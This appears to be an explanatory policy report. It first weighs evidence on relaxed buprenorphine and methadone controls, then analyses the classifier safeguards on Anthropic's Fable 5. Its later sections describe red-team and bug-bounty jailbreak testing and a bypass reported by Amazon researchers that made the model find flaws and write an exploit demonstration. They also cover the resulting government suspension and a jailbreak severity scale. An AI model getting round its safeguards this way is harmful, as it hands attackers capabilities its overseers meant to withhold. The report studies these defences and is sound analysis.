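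Dropping the training requirement had little effect. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* covers communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio from May 2020 to May 2022. It compares the number of patients who received the drug with the number projected from the trend before the change. None of the states had an immediate increase. By the end, the Massachusetts communities had 66 more patients than projected, or 1.7 percent, while growth in the Ohio communities had slowed. The whole study took place during the pandemic, which disrupted clinics but also made it easier to start treatment by video or phone, so the projections may be poor estimates of what would have happened without the change.

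The results were similar when the waiver itself ended. Chua and colleagues (2024, *New England Journal of Medicine*) found that more clinicians prescribed buprenorphine in the following year, but the number of patients filling prescriptions did not rise to match. Some of the new prescribers may have treated only one or two people, or patients who would otherwise have seen another prescriber.

Emergency physicians seemed especially likely to benefit from the end of the waiver, because they often see people just after an overdose and may have had no reason to get a waiver in advance. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found that their monthly prescriptions were falling by about 18 each month before the waiver ended and did not jump significantly when it did. Afterward they fell by about six each month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from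 19 fewer to seven more.

The authors concluded that the change had slowed the decline, which may be right, but the evidence is weak. The interval for the earlier trend, 9 to 27 fewer prescriptions a month, overlaps with the interval for the later trend, so the true rate of decline may hardly have changed. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who still needed a waiver.

Many clinicians with waivers had not used them. *The potential impact of clinical decision support* cites low prescribing among this group as a sign that other barriers mattered. In its survey, 64 percent of primary care clinicians without a waiver said they would be more likely to prescribe buprenorphine when the researchers took account of other influences on their practice, such as support with treatment decisions. Fewer would probably follow through, because their answers did not commit them to prescribing.

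Patients also face barriers that ending the waiver requirement did not remove. Some pharmacies do not stock buprenorphine. Some people cannot find a clinic that accepts their insurance, and others do not want treatment. Illicit fentanyl has also made treatment harder to start, because buprenorphine can cause sudden, severe withdrawal in someone who has recently used fentanyl.

Deaths are even weaker evidence of the change's effect. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 108,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2022, 105,000 in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024. The end of the waiver should not be credited with this decline, because the number of patients changed so little. The supply of illicit fentanyl was also changing, and naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, had become available without a prescription.

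Buprenorphine causes few overdose deaths. Tanz and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Network Open*, found the drug in 2.2 percent of overdose deaths from July 2019 to June 2021, and nearly all of those deaths also involved another drug. The share did not rise after the government let doctors start patients on buprenorphine remotely in 2020. This is reassuring about easier access, but the data end before Congress abolished the waiver.

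### Methadone: more doses at home

Methadone also treats opioid addiction, but it is more dangerous than buprenorphine. It slows breathing more and more as the dose rises, and an amount that is safe for a regular patient can kill a child or an adult without tolerance. Only specially licensed clinics can dispense it for addiction. Before the pandemic, federal rules required most new patients to go to the clinic nearly every day and swallow the dose in front of staff. In the first 90 days, they could take home one dose a week, plus doses for days when the clinic was closed. Patients had to wait two years to qualify for a month's supply.

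Crowded clinics became a danger in March 2020, so the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which regulates these clinics, let states allow up to 28 days of take-home doses for stable patients and up to 14 for less stable ones. The main fear was that patients would take too much or that someone else would take their doses.

Jones, Compton and colleagues (2022), in *JAMA Psychiatry*, compared overdose deaths that involved methadone with those that did not. Both rose sharply in March 2020, but after that only deaths without methadone kept rising. The share of overdose deaths that involved methadone fell from 4.5 percent in January 2019 to 3.2 percent in August 2021.

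Methadone's falling share of overdose deaths doesn't show that take-home doses were harmless. Illicit fentanyl was killing many more people, which would have reduced methadone's share even if take-home doses had caused some additional deaths. The monthly number of methadone deaths is more informative, but its jump in March 2020 is hard to interpret because it coincided with lockdowns, isolation and a jump in other overdoses as well as the new rules. Death certificates also don't show whether the methadone came from a clinic, a pain prescription or a dealer.

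Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *JAMA*, compared patients in Ontario, Canada, who had been taking methadone under daily supervision when the province relaxed its rules. Those who began receiving take-home doses had 6.9 overdoses per 100 person-years, compared with 9.5 among those who did not. They were also less likely to stop treatment, and the risk of a fatal overdose rises when patients stop.

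Doctors chose who got the extra doses, and they presumably favored patients who were doing well. The researchers adjusted for differences in the patients' records, but records may not show whether a patient has stable housing or has stopped using fentanyl. The study is good evidence that doctors could select patients for take-home doses without a rise in overdoses, but it does not show that overdoses would not rise if every patient received a month's supply.

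SAMHSA made the allowances permanent in a rule published in February 2024. Clinics can now give up to seven days of take-home doses in the first two weeks of treatment, up to 14 days from day 15, and up to 28 days from day 31. Staff must still judge whether each patient can store and use the doses safely. States can keep stricter rules, and clinics can decline to use the new limits. Patients still cannot get methadone for addiction on an ordinary pharmacy prescription.

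### Harm and access after loosening

None of the loosened controls has produced clear evidence of greater harm, but only methadone provides a real test, because many patients took home more of a dangerous drug and researchers looked for the deaths that critics had feared. Deaths from the pandemic and fentanyl could still have hidden a small increase. Ending the waiver barely changed the number of buprenorphine patients, so there was little additional use that could have caused harm. A lack of harm would therefore not show that much wider use was safe, although buprenorphine's pharmacology gives separate grounds for thinking so.

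Officials also chose to loosen controls where they already expected little harm, or where the restrictions were themselves dangerous, as daily clinic visits were in 2020. The results are therefore weaker evidence about drugs for which the earlier evidence was worse.

Abolishing the waiver for prescribing buprenorphine was not enough to widen the drug's use. Clinicians gained permission to prescribe it, but they still needed the time, confidence and willingness to treat people with addiction. The number of newly eligible prescribers was therefore a poor predictor of how many patients would get treatment. The stricter schedule for hydrocodone, by contrast, worked within a month because it prohibited refills and pharmacists had to stop filling them.

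## Claude Fable 5: general release behind classifiers

On June 9, 2026, about two months after restricting Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organizations, Anthropic released a slightly more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to all its customers. An automated check screens every request to Fable 5, somewhat as iPLEDGE checks every isotretinoin prescription. If the check flags a request, a weaker model usually answers it. Anthropic relied on this check rather than arguing that the model's abilities had turned out to be harmless.

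### From Project Glasswing to general release

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving its strongest models to organizations that protect important software, began with the Mythos Preview consortium in April. By June it had grown to about 200 organizations, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to release such a model to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

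By June Anthropic considered its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". In the month before launch it had doubled the number of staff working on them by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also wanted customers to have the model's other abilities, such as programming and financial analysis, as soon as possible, and accepted that the first safeguards would block some harmless work. It had a commercial motive too. The business research firm Forrester argues in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that a company about to sell shares to the public was never going to hold back its best model indefinitely.

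The decision depended on the safeguards, because the underlying model had not become less dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, with its safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5 succeeded in 88 percent of trials in a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for part of the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in 71 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, in 9 percent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, judged that the new model could attack small company networks with weak security if it already had access to them. The FDA, by contrast, ended three of the endothelin receptor antagonist programs because human data had weakened the evidence of harm.

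Anthropic released the model under two names. Fable 5 is the version for the general public, and Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists a version that would help with biology and chemistry but keep the cybersecurity safeguards.

### How the safeguards work

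Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. A competitor could use distillation to copy some of Fable's abilities and release them without safeguards.

A request about cybersecurity goes through these steps:

1. A probe, which is a small detector, examines the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic.
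2. If the probe flags the conversation, a second classifier examines it. This is a separate language model, and its verdict, together with the probe's, determines whether the system blocks the request.
3. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers a blocked request and a notice tells the user. Developers who use the API receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the fallback.

To train the second classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble likely jailbreaks, and added attacks from its own automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks, in which the model takes many actions in a row, because widespread abuse would depend on them.

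The fallback reduces the burden on people whose harmless requests the system blocks, since they still get an answer from a capable model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the release, points out that customers could also keep using Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before. The safeguards therefore restricted access only to new capabilities.

Anthropic added another classifier for work on building the most advanced AI models because it feared speeding up rivals that lacked comparable safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed the classifier to use the fallback too.

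The classifiers block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless. This safety margin makes them less likely to miss a harmful request. It also means that a minor jailbreak may unlock only something within the margin, such as routine defensive work, rather than the dangerous abilities beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, called this "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

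In July, after a suspension of the model that began three days after launch, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attacks that test a system's defenses); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
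| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, studying how malware works | Allow; blocks are probably false positives |

A classifier can't always separate legitimate requests from harmful ones by content alone. An employee testing a bank's defenses and a criminal planning to rob it may ask for the same exploit, but only the employee has the bank's permission. Anthropic therefore blocks such requests on Fable 5 and handles legitimate users through separate verification programs.

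The boundary between high and low risk also depends on what other companies' models can do, as does the baseline in an estimate of uplift. Once several rival models can find a flaw, Anthropic treats searching for it as low-risk, even if the flaw is as dangerous as before.

The last safeguard is 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic required this because an attacker can spread an operation over many requests that each look harmless. It said it would use the data only for safety, such as detecting new jailbreaks and finding false positives, and would not train new models on it. It also promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

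### The evidence at launch

In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers caused a fallback in less than 5 percent of sessions. This suggests most customers would seldom notice the safeguards, but the figure is an average across all customers, and a security engineer might see several fallbacks a day even if a lawyer never sees one. The figure also does not measure how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

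The company had more evidence about jailbreaks. Its announcement said that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. But according to the system card, nearly all of that testing was on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not on Fable 5.

| Test of the cybersecurity safeguards | Model tested | Effort | Result |
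|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
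| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | An exploit for one Firefox flaw; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns for each short task | Completed 5 percent of tasks, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

The private bounty did test the right model, but its 2,000 failed submissions cannot rule out a low success rate. Even if they were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.15 percent, and an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would then succeed about 15 times. The sample was probably not fair, because participants had no API access and could not automate their attacks as a criminal group might. Anthropic also had to verify participants, and the program was short, which limited the number of attempts.

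UK AISI's result is the most informative because its testers were skilled and worked on the final launch version. They made progress toward a universal jailbreak within days and were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. UK AISI cautioned that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the time it needed is not a fair way to compare Fable 5 with other models.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. The tests broadly support the claim that a jailbreak would be slow and expensive to develop. They can't show whether Anthropic would notice one before criminals had used it widely, because that depends on monitoring after release.

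When nobody was trying to get past the classifiers, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a benchmark for writing exploits. But flagging took an average of 27 turns, so the system does not always stop a long task at the start. Another tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. These results show good protection against casual misuse, but a determined attacker would not rely on public jailbreaks or single requests.

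### Biology: from a broad block to a narrower one

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough for Fable 5. It was concerned that well-funded groups would use the model for dangerous research, and its tests showed that the model could do more of the scientific work.

One of these tests paired six biologists with specialists in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three pairs included an expert in plant disease and three a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better plans than all the expert pairs. Independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took the results as a sign that the model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. However,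 the test included only six pairs, and all of them used the model, so it cannot show how much the model contributed to the results.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapons, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Launching with the block meant that a programmer could use Fable 5 immediately, but a patient who wanted to understand a blood test would get an answer from Opus.

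Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted requests from blocked ones. It described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data prepared from the revised rules and checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

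The new version of the classifier took effect on August 7. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, which means Fable 5 would now answer most of the biology requests that the old version blocked. By Anthropic's later judgment, then, most of those blocks were unnecessary.

The 85 percent figure is unclear because Anthropic has described it in two ways. The August announcement applies it to biology fallbacks in general, but *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is right, total fallbacks fell by less than 85 percent. The August announcement also doesn't give the number of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers missed, so outsiders can't tell whether risk rose as the burden fell.

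The update helped patients, students and medical staff more than researchers. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Much of this work is legitimate but hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack. To develop the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A request to study that venom might look like a request to make a poison.

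Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals a version of Mythos with looser biology safeguards but the same safeguards in other areas. By September 1 the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and by November researchers could apply through an expanded program.

Outsiders have little evidence to check the risk assessment behind these decisions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examines the September version of the model, notes that Anthropic let third parties review several other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological ones. This gap is significant because Anthropic was least confident in its own judgment about biology.

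### Output-only access

On August 21 Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's results to customers who cannot prompt the model themselves. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model toward an attack. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less to exploit.

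The first product to work this way was Claude Security, a scanning tool for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. An employee chooses part of the company's code, and Mythos 5 searches it for flaws. The tool returns each finding with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested repair. One of the models the company already uses can help the employee make the repair. A person must approve every patch.

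Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. A hospital could then buy one of these products to repair flaws in the hospital's software, and would not have to apply for access to Mythos. Many more organizations could benefit this way than through Glasswing, because Anthropic would not have to trust each of them with the model.

The findings can still be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits from vulnerability reports or patches. Output-only access is therefore safest when the customer owns the code and can fix it before anyone else learns of the flaw. Anthropic says Claude Security is for scanning code the customer owns, and that Anthropic and its partners have measures to keep the model to its intended task.

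A fixed tool is also less useful to experts. A defender may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, or attack a test network to see whether an alarm goes off. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program serves these users by giving vetted organizations looser safeguards, at first only on Opus and Sonnet, two less capable families of Claude models. In August Anthropic said it would add Mythos for some defensive work, and by November security teams could apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2.

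### Complaints about blocked work

Users began posting examples of blocked requests soon after the launch. Interconnects said the cybersecurity and biology filters were apparently "quite sensitive" and sometimes frustrating, but that Anthropic was acting within its rights and consistently with its stated views. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

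When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July after the suspension, it added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. This one account does not show how many customers left, or whether they chose models with weaker safeguards.

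Anthropic had said from the start that the first classifiers were stricter than it wanted and that it would narrow them. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1, with changes it expected to reduce cybersecurity interventions by about 60 percent per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company attributed this partly to a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but still not write exploits for them. Because some of the reduction came from permitting work that Anthropic had previously chosen to block, the 60 percent figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

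Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs without their source code still went to Opus. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor. The Fable 5.1 system card says the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Testing had not found a jailbreak in the most severe class.

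Anthropic kept much the same arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards, now at a lower price. Five months after the first general release, the public version still had strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and organizations that needed more access in those areas had to apply for Mythos.

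In most of Anthropic's apps, blocked biology requests still go to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Newer Opus models would give better answers, but they may be too capable to handle blocked requests. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic keeps using older models as the fallback, each release will widen the gap in quality between fallback answers and ordinary ones, making false positives worse for users.

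### The dispute over retention

Businesses had a different objection to the 30-day record. Some had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data, often because they handled confidential material. Forrester warned that the new rule overrode these contracts for any traffic to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with no way to opt out except by not using the models. It also objected that customers now depended on safeguards they did not operate, and that Anthropic alone decided the scope and sensitivity of those safeguards.

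Anthropic replied in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system developed with more than 100 customers. Prompts and answers stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring runs on them there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects confidential data, but a company may have to investigate its own employees. Anthropic might also find it harder to recognize an attack spread across several companies' accounts.

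Anthropic announced the new system before it was ready and planned to introduce it in phases from the fall. In June the company had required data retention for everyone, as a defense against attacks that span many requests. By September it was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention, even though the replacement was not yet available.

The exception still applied in November to eligible customers of Fable 5.2. It also covered Mythos 5.2 for members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had a no-retention agreement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has vetted these organizations, but its cybersecurity safeguards are looser for them than for the public. If an employee misused the model or a criminal stole a password, Anthropic might have no stored conversations to examine.

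## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a reported bypass

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's general release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a new classifier and the government lifted its controls.

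### The June 2 executive order

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order on AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model", meaning its cyber capabilities exceeded a threshold based on classified tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. After lobbying, the administration reportedly cut the access period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

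The order therefore allowed the government to vet a model before release, but only if the developer agreed. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance". This clause left agencies' existing powers under other laws in place, and Commerce used one of them to restrict Fable 5.

The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic released the model. The company had let the government test it anyway, and a person close to Anthropic said officials had approved the release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Several sources told Fox Business that the government had described the release to Anthropic as the first test case for the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

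### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to do security work its safeguards were supposed to block. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on June 11. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

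Accounts of the next day's calls between officials and Anthropic differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down but gave it no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

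It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that new regulations usually require. Commerce had also used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The head of its export control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

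Export law also explains why the order applied to foreign nationals. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in California and Anthropic's foreign employees, but it didn't cover Americans, even criminals. The privacy association IAPP argues that the restriction on foreigners was probably a side effect of using the only legal tool immediately available, not an attempt to cut off Europe.

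Commerce may not have had the authority to impose export controls on Fable 5. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code, and the export rules have treated cloud computing as a service they do not cover, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A lawsuit made a similar argument on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

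The government restored access in two steps:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | All customers | Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organizations on a government list |
| July 1 | All customers | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government let approved organizations use it, including their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials seem to have trusted a list of known users more than they trusted Fable 5's classifiers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

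Other defenders had to wait. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

### The dispute over the bypass

The government has given several reasons for its decision. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Harvard Law Review notes that he did not explain what these services could do with them. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that access had to remain restricted until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, and that this could happen within weeks.

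Officials also described the bypass as much more serious than Anthropic did. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a bypass that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The news outlet Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

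Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If these tests are right, the results in the report gave an attacker no ability that other models didn't already provide.

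Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, which Bracy describes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They wrote that the company's models were "quite good at finding flaws" but "not uniquely good", and that the suspension had taken the best tools away from defenders.

Anthropic's comparison does not show what the same prompts would have produced on harder targets, because weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. To find out, testers would have to use the technique on vulnerabilities that only a model as capable as Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities needed to find such vulnerabilities, but officials told Fox Business that it exposed all of them.

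The public evidence favors Anthropic because the company named the models it tested and the results those models reproduced, and Amazon and the government could check both. Kessler told the House committee that Commerce had acted on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, but the government does not appear to have published that evaluation.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop a different technique or an adapted version of the same one.

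Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", including the older one that Amazon had bypassed. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the assessment makes it harder to justify the suspension on the grounds that Fable 5 was poorly protected overall. Anthropic did not provide CAISI's test results or say how many attacks CAISI tried.

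The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic said Amazon's technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as part of its safety margin. The fix therefore burdened programmers further to block something that Anthropic considered unlikely to be dangerous.

Anthropic later relaxed this restriction. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's rules allow searching source code for vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to do this kind of search in June.

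Lutnick's June 30 letter said Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them together before a broad release.

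### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Glasswing partners. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four measures:

| Measure | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
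| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

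Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak that helped expert hackers a great deal but was very difficult to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

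Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with another one. Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a standard database attack from common tutorials, rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

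Another example uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned how to get into many systems whose owners did not know they were exposed. The jailbreak's position on the scale would then have depended on the other three scores.

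If someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, even if the prompt is public and works on the first try. The model has done the same thing as in the earlier case, but the attacker's other tools have improved since then.

The scale therefore measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, not how much damage the information could do. An attacker could use the model's answer against any computers still vulnerable to Log4Shell, but a free scanner would be just as helpful. Scoring jailbreaks this way is a sensible way to decide whether withdrawing one model would make anyone safer. However, a jailbreak's score can fall because a rival has released a model with weaker safeguards, even though the total danger has risen.

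The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain in Amazon's report was about zero, which would make it CJS-0. By the account officials gave Fox Business, the bypass opened all of Mythos's cyber abilities, so it would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth. But with the scale, both sides would have been testing whether the technique could make Fable 5 do something that other available models could not.

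The draft also does not specify when a government should restrict a model. Anthropic committed to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid.

### The argument over acting quickly

The government had reasons to act before it fully understood the bypass. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and the underlying model was better at writing exploits than any earlier Claude model. Testers at UK AISI had been making progress toward a universal jailbreak when Anthropic released Fable 5. If Amazon's technique had unlocked all of the model's exploit-writing abilities, attackers could have collected exploits while officials debated the evidence, and Anthropic could not have taken them back.

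However, a suspension also harms security because defenders lose the model too, and it does little to stop attackers if other models offer the same help. An official said other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos, according to Nolan. That gap is a good reason to worry about Mythos's full abilities, but it does not justify suspending Fable 5 over results that GPT-5.5 could match.

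The need to act quickly also justifies the first few days of the suspension better than the rest. Officials may not have been able to judge Amazon's report in an afternoon, but they had more than two weeks to examine it with Anthropic before they let Fable 5 return.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It argued that nobody outside the talks knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. It considered this worse in some ways than a formal approval system, which would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal basis was plausible but called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

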